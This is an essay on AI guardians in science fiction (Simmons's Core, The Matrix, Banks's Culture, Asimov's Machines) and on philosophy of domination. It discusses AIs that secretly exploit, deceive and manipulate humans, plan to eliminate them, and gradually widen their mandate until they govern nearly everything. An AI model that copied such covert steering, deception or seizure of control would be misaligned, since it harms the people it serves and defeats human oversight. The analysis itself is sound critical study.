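*Endymion* (1996) and *The Rise of Endymion* (1997) begin almost three centuries later. The Core has survived and now works in secret with the Catholic Church, which rules most of humanity by offering eternal life. Believers carry a cruciform, a cross-shaped parasite in the chest that rebuilds the body after death.

Father Duré had found the first cruciforms on Hyperion, in a village of people who had died and revived so often that they had become sexless and simple-minded. Saunders also mentions this brain damage in *AIPolitics 17.5*. Horrified by his own cruciform, Duré tied himself to a tree that discharges electricity and burned there repeatedly for years until the parasite dropped off. The Church's version doesn't cause the decline, because the Core has shown the Church how to prevent it. In return, the Core regains the connection to billions of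 human brains that it lost with the gates.

The second bargain is harder to leave than the first, because giving up the cruciform means eventual permanent death, while giving up farcasters meant losing a job or a house. The Church also has a strong reason not to examine its supplier too closely. The arrangement no longer depends on a single network that a government could destroy, because every believer carries a piece of it.

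Aenea, Lamia's daughter, can free people from the cruciform by giving them a little of her blood to drink, which also lets them sense other minds, living and dead. Raul Endymion, a former soldier, protects her as the Church's forces chase them from planet to planet, and they fall in love. The Church captures her and burns her to death. People across human space feel her die, and the Church's rule collapses as they give up their cruciforms. Raul then learns that before her death she had travelled forward in time to spend almost two years with him on Earth. Other powers had moved the planet out of the Core's reach, though everyone believed it had been destroyed.

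Gladstone ended the exploitation with an order that nobody else could debate. Each of Aenea's followers chooses to leave, knowing what they will lose. Her method takes longer, but it works against a parasite that cannot be shut down from one central point.

### Human batteries in *The Matrix*

The film *The Matrix* (1999) uses a simpler version of the same idea. When the rebel leader Morpheus wakes Neo, a computer hacker, Neo learns that his world is a simulation and that machines have kept his real body in a pod to harvest its energy. An agent of the machines later shoots Neo dead inside the simulation, but he revives, destroys the agent and promises to show everyone else the truth.

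Morpheus says that a human body produces more bioelectricity than a 120-volt battery and over 25,000 BTUs of heat, which the machines combine with "a form of fusion". A BTU is a unit of energy, so the figure means little without a length of time. WhatCulture's *The Matrix* gives 356 BTUs an hour for a person at rest, so producing 25,000 would take almost three days.

In more familiar units, 356 BTUs an hour is 104 watts, or about 2,150 kilocalories a day, roughly what the person has to eat. Syfy makes the basic objection from thermodynamics, that a body can only convert the energy it receives. Most of this energy also comes out as lukewarm heat, which is hard to use. An ideal engine running between a body at 37°C (310 kelvin) and surroundings at 10°C (283 kelvin) could turn at most

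1 − 283/310 ≈ 8.7 percent

of the heat into work, or about 9 watts. If the machines burned the food in a power station with an efficiency of 40 percent, they would get 42 watts and wouldn't need the person. A list quoted by the screenwriter John August adds that machines with fusion reactors have no need of body heat at all. It suggests that brains would make more sense as processors.

Fans often claim that this was the original plan and that the studio thought audiences wouldn't understand it, but that account is doubtful. Others say the script always had batteries, and the processors come from a short story Neil Gaiman wrote to promote the film.

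### What a borrowed brain is worth

The Core's use of brains is only slightly more plausible than the batteries. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, with perhaps a quadrillion connections between them. If each connection passes one signal a second, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. A high-end AI chip today performs about as many and uses around a kilowatt, including its cooling.

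If a hundred billion people each passed through a gate four times a day, and the Core got a full second of each brain every time, it would gain 400 billion brain-seconds a day. A full second is generous, since the trip is supposed to be instantaneous. The total equals about 4.6 million brains working around the clock. The same number of today's chips would need 4.6 gigawatts, which four or five large nuclear reactors could supply. Nobody knows how many operations a brain is worth, so this estimate could be far too low. Even if it is a thousand times too low, the chips would need about a quarter of the power humanity uses now. A civilization that can join 200 planets with gates could surely supply that.

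Brains might offer something besides speed. They use only about 20 watts each, and perhaps they can do something that the Core's own minds can't, as Sledge could for Williamson's humanoids. But the Core grew a human body for Johnny, so it could presumably grow brains in tanks instead of using those of citizens. It could also have asked for permission, since many people would lend their brains for a second in exchange for a home with a room on another planet. They would be less willing if they knew that the Core was using them to build a god that might have no place for them, which explains the secrecy better than any shortage of processors.

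Still, a small benefit can be worth stealing if it takes almost no effort. The Core already had the gates, and people were walking through them anyway. This explains the theft, but not why the Core would feed, house or protect humans for the sake of their brains. Gladstone concludes that when the Core came to think it needed less computing from people, it planned to get rid of nearly all of them, which fits the calculation.

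The later novels offer another reason for the theft. TV Tropes notes that the AIs in these books evolved through competition and predation. Simmons traces their ancestry to Tierra, a real experiment by the biologist Thomas Ray in which small programs competed for a computer's time and some survived by using other programs' code. On this account, the Core lives off other minds because its ancestors did, whether or not it still needs to.

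Wheeler (2017), in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, proposes a political explanation for the film. The machines may have had laws that would otherwise have required genocide, and farming humans let them avoid it without starting a civil war. Nothing in the film confirms this, but it resembles the stalemate in the Core. The Ultimates' use for human brains gives the Stables an argument against the Volatiles, even if the brains aren't very useful.

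Making the superintelligence a parasite solves a plot problem for the writers. A superintelligence that needs nothing from people has no obvious reason to keep them, and they have nothing to withhold from it. If it needs their brains or their heat, it has a reason to keep them alive, and they have a secret to discover and a way to hurt it. The parasite also lets Simmons write about colonialism and about what Gladstone calls humanity's "fatal attraction to the toys granted us by our own creations". The numbers don't work, but that does little to weaken the theme, because people can become dangerously dependent on a supplier whatever the supplier wants from them. It is, however, a reason to doubt that a real superintelligence would farm humans.

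### Why comfort proves so little

Like Sledge in his rooms over the garage, the Hegemony's citizens could not easily tell how they were being treated, because neglect, kind steering and exploitation can feel the same to the people living under them. Their commutes would have been just as pleasant if the Core had given them the gates out of kindness or had lost interest in them. Asimov's Machines and Aineko also hid their steering, though only the Machines meant it kindly.

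Long experience doesn't help much either. Suppose a citizen thinks the Core is equally likely to be kind or parasitic. She believes there is a 95 percent chance that a kind Core would give people three quiet centuries, and a 90 percent chance that a parasitic one would, since it also wants its hosts calm. After those centuries, her confidence that the Core is kind should rise from 50 percent to about 51.

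She needs evidence that the two kinds of guardian would not both produce. The Hegemony got some, but mostly by luck.

| Clue | How it reached people | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| The Core's factions | An AI in a human body confided in a detective | Some AIs wanted humanity dead |
| The Ousters' denial | The Consul went to their fleet and asked | Somebody else was attacking the Hegemony |
| The body that destroyed itself | Admiral Lee's crew examined it | The attackers came from the Core |
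| Corpses in the labyrinths | The Shrike showed Father Duré the future | The shelters were a trap |
| The Core's location | A dead poet's copy spoke in a dream | Where Gladstone could strike |

Real inhabitants couldn't count on visions or dreams. An informer like Johnny is possible, especially if the guardian is many minds that disagree, but informers can lie. According to TV Tropes, the later books reveal that the AI who first described the Ultimate Intelligence was lying most of the time to manipulate the heroes. The self-destroying body is better evidence because human officers could see it for themselves. But they got the body only because the Core had begun an open attack, and a guardian content to keep exploiting humans in secret would never have sent one.

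The body and the Ousters' denial revealed that the Core was lying about the war, but not that it was using human brains. To learn that, people had to rely on minds that came from the Core.

Humans might have tried to measure the theft directly. If passing through a gate tires the brain, regular travellers should react slightly more slowly just after a trip. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to pass through a gate or stay at home. With about 40,000 people in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a slowdown as small as 2 percent of the normal spread between individuals. But they would need clocks, implants and records that the Core couldn't alter, and the Hegemony had few of those. The Core might also leave each brain unchanged, in which case the experiment would find nothing.

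The Ousters were the most useful check the Hegemony had, because they lived without the gates and could contradict the Core. In *Hyperion*, the Consul calls them the only branch of humanity free to travel between the stars without the Core's control. The Hegemony's citizens had learned to think of them as barbarians, and the Consul says the Hegemony had put them next on its list for extinction. Inhabitants of a real preserve could try to keep such a group, with its own ships, instruments and archives, and talk to it regularly.

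## Which arrangements last and which are disguised management

The table compares all the cases using the five questions that showed Sledge's exemption was weak. In a few cases, the residents are aliens or robots and humans are the stronger side.

| Case | Who can revoke it | What residents know | What they can decide against the guardian's wish | Exit | What the guardian gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
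| Sledge's rooms | The humanoids | Who the guardian is, but not that it is watching | Nothing | None | An invention |
| Ball's zoo | The aliens | Nothing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Asimov's Machines | The Machines | Two people have guessed | Nothing that lasts | None | Obedience to the First Law |
| The Polity | Earth Central | Who rules, but not all it does | Little, apart from a world's right to leave | Emigrate, secede or become a haiman | People it can improve |
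| Nayler's Union | Parliaments, on paper | That AIs govern | Little in practice | Dismiss the AIs, on paper | Nothing obvious |
| The Culture | The Minds | Who runs things, but not every plot | No known example | Leave without the technology, or become an AI | Company |
| Prime Directive planets | Starfleet's captains | Usually nothing | Most things, until a captain finds an exception | Invent warp drive | A check on its own ambitions |
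| Contact's control planets | Contact | Nothing | Almost anything | None without Contact | Data |
| *Accelerando*'s refugees | Any mind that wants their matter | That the minds exist | Nothing | Flee farther, or stop being human | Nothing |
| The Macxes under Aineko | Aineko | Little, until it tells them | Nothing | A bargain | Useful work and a hobby |
| The Eschaton's colonies | The Eschaton | Its one rule | Nothing about time travel | None | Its own survival |
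| The Slow Zone | Perhaps nobody | Often nothing | No known guardian | A slow voyage outward | Unknown |
| Virga | Whoever has Candesce's key | Few know the reason | Whether to use the key | Turn Candesce off | Safety from Artificial Nature |
| Tech locks | The community | The settings | The settings | Another manifold | Its way of life |
| Earth under the sophons | The Trisolarans | That the sophons are there | A truce, by threat | A few starships | A planet to settle |
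| Black domain | Nobody, once complete | The plan, at least at first | No guardian | None | Safety for both sides |
| Panga's robots | The humans | The terms | Whether to return | Return whenever they like | Peace, but no workforce |
| Egan's fleshers | Citizens and gleisners | That they live apart | Whether to upload | Upload | Nothing they need |
| Humans under the Presger treaty | The Presger | The treaty, but not how the Presger read it | No known example | None | Unknown |
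| Chiang's scientists | The metahumans | Some results, but not the aims | No known conflict | Gene therapy, before birth only | Nothing obvious |
| The Hegemony | The Core | A false story | Whether to keep the gates | Live as the Ousters do | Stolen computing |
| The Matrix | The machines | Nothing, except for the rebels | Nothing until they wake | Wake up | Energy |

Most of these guardians can end the arrangement without asking anyone. Schroeder's tech locks are the clearest exception, since the community that lives under them also sets them. In arrangements where people can catch up with the guardian, they often have to stop being baseline humans to do it. Knowing about the arrangement protects residents less than one might expect. Klurhammon's farmers knew exactly who ruled them, but that didn't keep the runcible gate out. People in the Slow Zone know nothing about the Zones, yet as far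 as anyone can tell, nobody runs their lives.

### How each kind of restraint holds up

Guardians in these stories hold back for different reasons. Some have built-in values or have grown fond of people. The Culture's Minds also care what other Minds think. The Eschaton acts from self-interest, the Presger keep a treaty, physics stops the Powers from entering the Slow Zone, and the Vile Offspring are indifferent.

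Physical limits hold up best when a guardian's goals change, because they work whatever the guardian wants. Self-interest can also survive such a change. The Eschaton would probably keep its ban on time travel even if it stopped caring about people, though it might withdraw everything else it allows. Built-in values are less secure, because a mind that values human life has a reason to resist losing that value but can still reinterpret it, as the Machines and Giskard did with the First Law. Peer pressure works if one Mind changes and the others notice, but not if they all change together. A treaty lasts while each side still wants what it got, and nobody knows what the Presger got. Indifference involves no commitment, so the arrangement can end as soon as the guardian finds a use for people's matter.

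A new rival is most dangerous to people whose guardian is indifferent, since the guardian has no reason to defend them. A lone guardian that values people would defend them but might lose. The Culture's citizens are safer because the Minds are numerous and won the Idiran war. A third party can also strengthen a treaty, as when fear of the Presger stopped Anaander from attacking Athoek's AIs. Physical limits stop only those rivals whose machines can't work under them.

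Self-interested guardians become more dangerous as humans advance, because a stronger population threatens whatever the guardians are protecting. The Trisolarans crippled human physics centuries before their fleet could arrive. Physical limits become less reliable as humans advance, because capable people find ways to break them. Human progress should strengthen a treaty, because it gives the weaker side more to bargain with.

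In a disaster, people need somebody who cares about them and can act. A law of physics can't be suspended for an emergency, an indifferent guardian does nothing, and the Core would have rescued its hosts only while it needed their brains. Separation by agreement also works badly in a disaster unless the two sides have prepared for one, because the rescuers arrive as strangers.

The features that make a preserve last often differ from those that make it good to live in. A finished black domain would probably outlast everything else in the table, but nobody inside could ever leave or call for help. Combining a physical barrier with caring neighbours is difficult, because a barrier that keeps out hostile minds also keeps out rescuers. Candesce can let rescuers in only because it has a key.

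### How long a preserve could last

A simple calculation shows how reliable a guardian would have to be. Suppose that the chance of its revoking the arrangement is the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance that the arrangement survives for *t* years is then

(1 − *p*)^*t*.

Banks says that the Culture formed about 9,000 years ago. If *p* is the chance that a guardian changes its mind in any given year, an arrangement has an even chance of lasting that long when (1 − *p*)^9000 = ½, which gives a *p* of about 0.0077 percent, or one in 13,000. If *p* is 1 percent, the policy has only an even chance of lasting 69 years. Banks expects the Culture to continue for thousands of generations. An even chance of lasting even 2,000 generations of a century each would require a *p* of about 0.00035 percent.

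Having several guardians can make the arrangement much less or much more likely to last, depending on whether they can stop one another. If any one of *N* independent guardians can end the arrangement, as any expansionist mind could in *Accelerando*, the chance of survival falls to (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*). But if the guardians police one another, the others may stop one that turns against people. Suppose they always correct it within the year, unless a majority turn in the same year. With three guardians, the yearly chance of failure is then 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is much smaller than *p* when *p* is small.

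| Who must turn to end the arrangement | Highest yearly *p* for an even chance of 9,000 years | Years until survival is only an even chance, if *p* is 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The only guardian | 0.0077 percent | 69 |
| Any one of three | 0.0026 percent | 23 |
| Any one of five | 0.0015 percent | 14 |
| Two of three in the same year | 0.51 percent | About 2,300 |
| Three of five in the same year | 2 percent | About 70,000 |

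Five guardians that police one another can each be about 260 times less reliable than a lone guardian and still give people the same chance of reaching 9,000 years. This is the best numerical argument for living among many Minds instead of under one Earth Central.

The argument depends on the guardians failing independently. Suppose five guardians each have a 2 percent chance of turning in any year, but also share a design flaw with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of turning them all at once. The period with at least an even chance of survival drops from 9,000 years to about 640. The Culture's AIs design one another within the same broad limits, so a shared flaw is a reasonable worry.

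*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that human safeguards have a similar weakness. A central bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its officials. These checks are partly independent, so one can make up for another. But they all require overseers who can judge what the institution is doing, so they fail together if a superintelligence is too far beyond its overseers.

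The calculation also assumes that a guardian decides at random each year whether to revoke the arrangement, whereas a real one might be firmly committed or not committed at all. Suppose people think it equally likely that their guardian will never revoke the arrangement or has a 1 percent chance of doing so each year. After 500 quiet years, they can be more than 99 percent confident that it never will. They still won't know why, since a guardian that exploits people may be as steadfast as one that cares about them. Some arrangements also have an end date, even if centuries pass quietly before it. The Core's Ultimates needed people only until they had finished building their god.

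The residents might end the arrangement themselves. Banks argues that in space "the forces of repression need to win every time", while rebels need to win only once. If a revolt had a 1 percent chance of success each century, there would be about a 60 percent chance of at least one success within 9,000 years. But Banks had human empires in mind, and a revolt against a superintelligence might have no chance of success.

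A preserve can also shrink without anyone revoking it. Rost describes how a superintelligence with a limited mandate could end up governing nearly everything. Legislatures might give it one new subject at a time because it had handled the last one well. It might exceed its powers in an emergency, and people might approve afterwards because it had saved them. Or it might point out, correctly, that the problem it was in charge of depended on several others. Nayler's parliaments could lose their power this way even if every vote were counted properly, and so gradually that no one could say in which year it happened.

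### A test for disguised management

A long-lasting preserve may still leave its residents with no real say. The test is whether the outcome would change if people chose against the guardian's wish on something it cares about. If it wouldn't, the guardian is managing them, and if they also believe the decision was theirs, the management is disguised. Klurhammon's gate was an example of open management.

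In *Domination and Subordination*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) describes several ways to interfere with a choice, which help in looking for a guardian's hidden management. Someone can remove an option, replace it with a different one, misrepresent it or make a credible threat. A person who controls the agenda can remove an option without force by keeping it from coming up. Asimov's Machine misrepresented an option when it gave Villafranca figures that would fail. The drone that recruited Gurgeh also misrepresented an option, and it made a threat.

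Asimov's Machines are plainly disguised management, because they adjust for every act of disobedience. The Culture is harder to classify because the answer depends on the decision. The Peace faction refused to fight the Idirans and stayed out of the war, so its refusal counted, although it took ships with it and therefore probably Minds as well. Gurgeh's refusal would have counted for much less, because Special Circumstances would probably have found another way to pressure him, or another player. The Culture's citizens seem to govern their own lives and habitats, but not the secret plans of the Minds.

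The Eschaton announces its ban on time travel openly, on carved monuments, but Martin's sabotage of the New Republic's fleet was disguised management. The test gives no answer for most other decisions, because the Eschaton doesn't seem to mind what people choose. It also gives no answer for Ball's zoo or Chiang's scientists, because nobody knows of a choice that the guardian opposed. The absence of a known conflict is weaker evidence of freedom than a choice that people made and kept despite the guardian's opposition.

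Humans in the Hegemony keep a surprising amount of real power to decide. The Core could not stop Gladstone from destroying the farcasters, the decision that hurt the Core most. People can therefore be severely exploited and still have such power. They can also lose it without being exploited, as with Asimov's Machines, which take nothing for themselves but leave people no decision that matters.

A guardian could avoid the test by shaping what people want, so that they never choose against it. Aineko changed how the Macxes felt about their past, and if Jacobs is right about Marain, the Minds shape their citizens' thinking through language. The question then is what people would have chosen if the guardian had left their upbringing and feelings alone, which is much harder to answer. A guardian that knows people are testing it could also let them win an argument it doesn't care much about.

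The clearest example of real self-government under a stronger power comes from *Star Trek*. Picard wanted open contact with the Malcorians, but the *Enterprise* left when their leader refused.

### Masters who never interfere

Picard could have stayed, and the Malcorians could not have made him go. This matters to republicans in the philosophical sense, who understand freedom as non-domination. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) takes being free to mean not being subject to the will of anyone, "even a benevolent other". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a well-meaning master who has the right to whip his slaves but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom were only the absence of interference, his slaves would have a good deal of freedom, which many people find absurd.

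Interference can also occur without domination. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, gives the example of a man who wants to drink less. He hands a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only after 24 hours' notice. The friend restricts his choice without dominating him, because the man set the terms. A village under Schroeder's tech locks is in roughly this position if the villagers really agree on the settings.

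Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the theory to superintelligence and concludes that even a friendly one would enslave us. He argues that a government is compatible with freedom only if its citizens can contest its decisions and ultimately overthrow it, and nobody expects to be able to overthrow a superintelligence. He also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", by which free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. People who knew they depended on an AI's goodwill would have reason to flatter it, as pets please their owners. Building in benevolence wouldn't help unless the AI were unable to act against people's interests, and making its values permanent would make any mistake in them permanent too. The 2025 paper *Digital Domination* makes a broader case for republican liberty in AI, based on Pettit's earlier definition of domination, in which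 the dominator can interfere "with impunity and at will".

Critics reply that only interference makes people unfree. Under what Moen calls pure negative freedom, you are free to do something as long as nobody prevents you, whatever powers they have. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer hold a version of this view, and Goldwater explains that they judge the danger from a powerful person by how likely it is. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but prefers to forage and meditate alone. Kramer thinks the neighbours lose no freedom by living near the giant. By the same reasoning, a Culture citizen who lives for 400 years under a guardian with a *p* of 0.0077 percent is almost entirely free, since the chance that it turns in that time is only 3 percent.

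Pettit answers that freedom is a status, which a slave lacks however kind the master. He still takes probability into account. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, say that freedom depends on how likely people are to be safe if a powerful agent does want to interfere. Suppose one guardian has a 0.0077 percent chance each year of wanting to end a preserve and would certainly succeed. Another has a 7.7 percent chance of wanting to, but the residents' defences fail only once in a thousand attempts. Both preserves should last equally long. Carter and Kramer would consider the two groups of residents about equally free, but Pettit would say that only the second comes close to being free. The Culture resembles the first preserve, so its long history doesn't answer his objection.

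Simpson thinks nobody could meet Pettit's standard of freedom. He imagines three masters, any two of whom could overpower a slave by acting together. The slave does what he likes, but only because all three are kind and choose not to combine against him. Everyone who lives among other people is in the same position, since even a king's neighbours could overpower him together. Simpson concludes that freedom must be possible even when only other people's good character restrains them. If he is right, citizens who live among decent Minds may be free.

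Lovett and Pettit reply that a group dominates someone only if it is already able to act together. Its members would need to know that they all wanted to interfere, and to have a plan that each knew the others knew. Two strangers who live near a park can't easily find out whether they both want to attack a jogger, so they don't dominate her. This is a good answer for the park, but it doesn't work well for the Culture because the conspirators in *Excession* easily found out that they shared a goal. Lovett and Pettit admit that a few masters might combine so easily that their slave has good reason to fear them.

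Rost thinks republican theory needs new work before it can deal with superintelligence. Republicans normally respond to domination by reforming an institution, for example by narrowing its powers or replacing its officials, but there is no institution to reform when the domination comes from a permanent gap in ability.

In another reply, *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this must be bad. He points out that Sparrow's argument would also give us a reason to hope that God does not exist. He then describes a future in which decadent humans decide to attack every alien civilization that might threaten their luxury. He argues that a superintelligence that could stop them would be better than one that could not, even though it would dominate them. He compares such a superintelligence to a parent, and suggests that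 people should want as much freedom as they can have under a dominator that steps in only for the right reasons.

The Organians' peace fits Luck's argument well, since few people would defend Kirk's right to fight. But Earth Central also believed it had the right reasons when it colluded with Erebus, and its citizens could not correct it. Luck admits he isn't confident a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent. The comparison with parents is also imperfect, because children normally become their parents' equals, while most of the guardians in the table will stay ahead of baseline humans forever.

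A superintelligence that cannot interfere does not dominate anyone. Vinge's Slow Zone comes closest to this if nobody made the Zones, although a Power might still send agents there.

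## How these stories are used in arguments about AI

Philosophers who write about domination mostly invent their own examples, such as Kramer's gentle giant. People who run AI companies often use novels instead, especially Banks's. They tend to cite the Culture as a future worth having, while their critics think it makes rule by machines look better than it is.

### The Culture as a goal

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, ends *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on what powerful AI could achieve if everything goes right, by discussing *The Player of Games*. In his retelling, Azad is so complex that players' strategies reflect their politics, and Gurgeh defeats the Emperor. Amodei takes this to show that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy", even in a game designed by a ruthless society. He thinks they win because they come from many small moral judgements that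 are hard to reject. For example, most people agree that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases, and it is then easy to agree that every child deserves that protection equally. He argues that such judgements eventually lead to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values, and that AI could get people there sooner.

The novel gives Amodei some support, since Gurgeh does play in the Culture's style by the end, but Banks decided who would win. Amodei also leaves out that a drone blackmailed Gurgeh into playing, and that Special Circumstances sent him to bring down the Empire without telling him so. A reader could conclude that deceit was part of the winning strategy. The Culture is an odd example for an argument that ends in the rule of law, because it has no laws.

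Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei considers what people will live on once AI does nearly everything better and more cheaply. One possibility he lists is an economy in which AI systems give humans resources for whatever the systems think is worth rewarding, based on judgement that ultimately comes from human values. People in that economy would be living in a preserve, since the AIs could change how much they receive. He says that all his suggestions have many possible problems. He worries less about whether people will find meaning, because most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. That argument would comfort many people, but it wouldn't help Gay in Williamson's story, because she wanted to be a great violinist.

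The blog post *machina deus* claims that the essay shows "a deep longing for a submission to gods", citing the essay's title, which comes from a poem, and its ending about the Culture. This is weak evidence, given that the essay also says people should have autonomy and responsibility over their own lives.

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, opens with a scene from the film *Contact*. A panel asks an astronomer what one question she would ask aliens, and she says she would ask how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Amodei wishes people had the answer. He takes only the question from the film, so his argument doesn't depend on whether its aliens are realistic.

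*The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects statements by other technology leaders. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has called the Culture novels "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) In 2020 he said they show how the universe would look after humanity has built AI and lives alongside it. In the novels, however, Earth's people did not build the Minds, and the Culture was already thousands of years old when the *Arbitrary* came to study Earth in 1977.

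Elon Musk described himself in 2018 as a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", and his family office is registered under the name Excession. According to the Language Log post *The future of AI*, he said at the 2024 VivaTech conference that AI would probably bring the "space socialism" of the Culture. Jeff Bezos called Banks a huge personal favourite when Amazon was planning a television series, and Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his book club in 2015.

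### Influence or shared taste

These leaders' companies expect AI to disrupt people's work and lives at first, then bring plenty for everyone once it becomes superintelligent. Boucher and McAvan think the Culture makes the disruption easier to excuse, because it offers an attractive picture of what comes later. Special Circumstances adds a second excuse, because it does wrong in secret to bring about good. Boucher and McAvan compare it to the German jurist Carl Schmitt's state of exception, in which a ruler suspends the normal rules to meet a threat. They conclude that the novels, read without irony, make government by superintelligent systems seem normal and leave out democratic choice.

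They argue that Banks's novels offer a ready-made vision that people can use to justify what they are doing, but they don't claim that anyone is simply trying to make the novels come true. They also quote a stronger complaint by Stross, who had written in Scientific American in 2023 that billionaires had mistaken cautionary tales for a road map.

A decision that somebody made differently because of Banks would show influence, but Boucher and McAvan don't identify one. Their evidence is mostly recommendations, interviews and names. The same interest in thinking machines may lead a teenager both to read these stories and, later, to found an AI company. Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen have invested in the same industry, but the paper lists other favourites for them, including Tolkien. Hassabis's word "formative" is the best evidence of influence because he is describing his own past, though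 it doesn't show which of his decisions the books affected.

Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. The paper's abstract lists Sam Altman of OpenAI among Banks's declared admirers, but its text says only that commentators associate his company with the Culture. The paper says that Musk named two rockets after ships in *Excession*, but the names belong to the floating platforms where his rockets land, and they come from *The Player of Games*. It also says that Amodei thinks the Culture's values win because the Culture uses AI to cut short competition and violence, but he gives a different reason.

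The charge that the novels give company leaders an excuse has somewhat better support. Amodei keeps the pleasant society and leaves out the blackmail, as in the kind of reading Boucher and McAvan describe. But he does so while arguing for democracy, and none of the leaders they quote cites Special Circumstances to excuse anything. Their evidence shows that these leaders like the same novels and that at least one reads them selectively, but not that the novels changed what any company did.

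### Tegmark's scenarios

In his nonfiction book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes many of the same arrangements. He sets out twelve possible futures, five of which closely match cases in fiction, and considers for each whether a superintelligence exists and whether humans are in control, safe and happy.

| Tegmark's scenario | How it works | Nearest case in fiction |
|---|---|---|
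| Libertarian utopia | People, uploads and superintelligences live in separate or mixed zones and respect one another's property | Egan's fleshers and citizens, though the citizens want no land |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | The Polity |
| Protector god | A hidden AI looks after people but lets them feel in control | Asimov's Machines |
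| Gatekeeper | An AI interferes only as much as it must to prevent another superintelligence | The Eschaton, which bans time travel instead |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some people, who feel like animals in a zoo | The Macxes under Aineko |

Tegmark's zookeeper AI might keep humans out of curiosity, as people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. Its captives know they are in a zoo, unlike the humans in Ball's zoo hypothesis. Tegmark's protector god has to allow some preventable suffering, because a world without any would reveal that the god exists.

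The scenarios are easier to compare side by side, because no likeable hero or frightening villain makes the reader favour one. But a short description can hide a difficulty that a plot would expose. The libertarian utopia depends on superintelligences continuing to honour the property of people who can't defend it, and *Accelerando* shows what happens when they don't. A protector god also seems less gentle once the reader knows about Villafranca, who lost his post for following the Machine's figures. Tegmark evidently saw the value of a plot, because he opens his book with a story about a team that secretly uses an AI called Prometheus to make money and then take over the world.

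### The case against fictional evidence

In 2007 Yudkowsky published an essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence". He complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people often replied by citing the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. People reason as if they had watched the events in these stories happen, though nobody claims the stories are true, and they ask how the real case will differ from the film. Psychologists call this anchoring, where people start from whatever comes to mind first and adjust too little.

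Yudkowsky also pointed out that a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, while a storyteller has to choose one. He joked about a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 percent. Details make a story more convincing, but every added detail makes it less likely to come true. If a fictional future depends on ten independent details, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

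Some philosophers nevertheless think people can learn from fiction, because philosophy also relies on invented cases. Noël Carroll argued in "The Wheel of Virtue" (2002) that if a philosopher's thought experiment can produce knowledge, a novel that works in the same way can too. Catherine Elgin, in "Fiction as Thought Experiment" (2014), compared fiction to a laboratory experiment, which isolates a factor that usually occurs with others. In a footnote, Amodei gives a similar reason for breaking his own rule against discussing science fiction, which he calls "one of our only sources of expansive thought experiments about the future".

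Yudkowsky's warning is compatible with this defence, because a thought experiment doesn't need to be likely. Gurgeh's story shows the difference between being threatened and being deceived, which would hold even if no Mind ever existed. He knows that a drone is blackmailing him into the journey, but not that it works for the people who want him to go.

A story can also show that an arrangement could fail in a certain way. Williamson's humanoids are ordered only to serve and protect people, yet they take away people's freedom. This one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that every machine given those orders will leave people free. But the story has to be coherent. *The Matrix* can't show that machines might farm people for energy, because the people consume more energy than they give back.

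Sometimes a story brings out a premise that an argument had hidden, such as Calvin's unargued step from "a human being" to "humanity".

One way to check a lesson drawn from a story is to imagine a different ending. If the Emperor's shot had killed Gurgeh in Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games*, Special Circumstances would still have deceived him, so the lesson about deception doesn't depend on how the plot turns out. But fewer readers would think the mission was worth it. Banks chose where the shot landed, so the novel can't show whether such missions usually turn out well.

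### What makes a publishable story

The whole collection of stories is also biased, because plots need conflict and writers rarely describe a preserve where nothing goes wrong for 9,000 years. Suppose that 10 percent of the guardians writers imagine would eventually betray their humans, and that a story with a betrayal is 20 times as likely to be published as one without. Then about 69 percent of published guardians would betray their humans. These numbers are invented, but they show why we learn more about publishing than about superintelligence from counting stories.

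Readers also want heroes on a human scale, so Kirk talks a computer into destroying itself, Cormac kills Earth Central, and Gladstone finds the place where her warships can hurt the Core. Yudkowsky objected to the Culture partly because people had lost the leading role in their own history, and most novelists let people keep that role. Their stories probably make superintelligences look easier to defeat than they would be. The need for conflict also makes preserves look more fragile, and there is no reason to expect the two distortions to cancel out.

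Yudkowsky's essay quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. Such a film wouldn't be much fun to watch. The need to entertain also favours preserves, because a writer who wants both a superintelligence and human characters has to invent some reason for it to leave people alive. The large number of preserves in science fiction is therefore no evidence that a real superintelligence would keep one.

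Vinge described a harder problem, that writers can't think like a mind far beyond their own. One of his first stories, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), is about a chimpanzee with artificially increased intelligence. He never wrote the important sequel, about the first human to receive the same treatment. When he tried something similar, John W. Campbell, who had also edited Asimov, sent a rejection that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In his 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity", Vinge wrote that authors who tried to carefully extrapolate technology felt "an opaque wall across the future". His Zones let him set a novel among minds he could still imagine.

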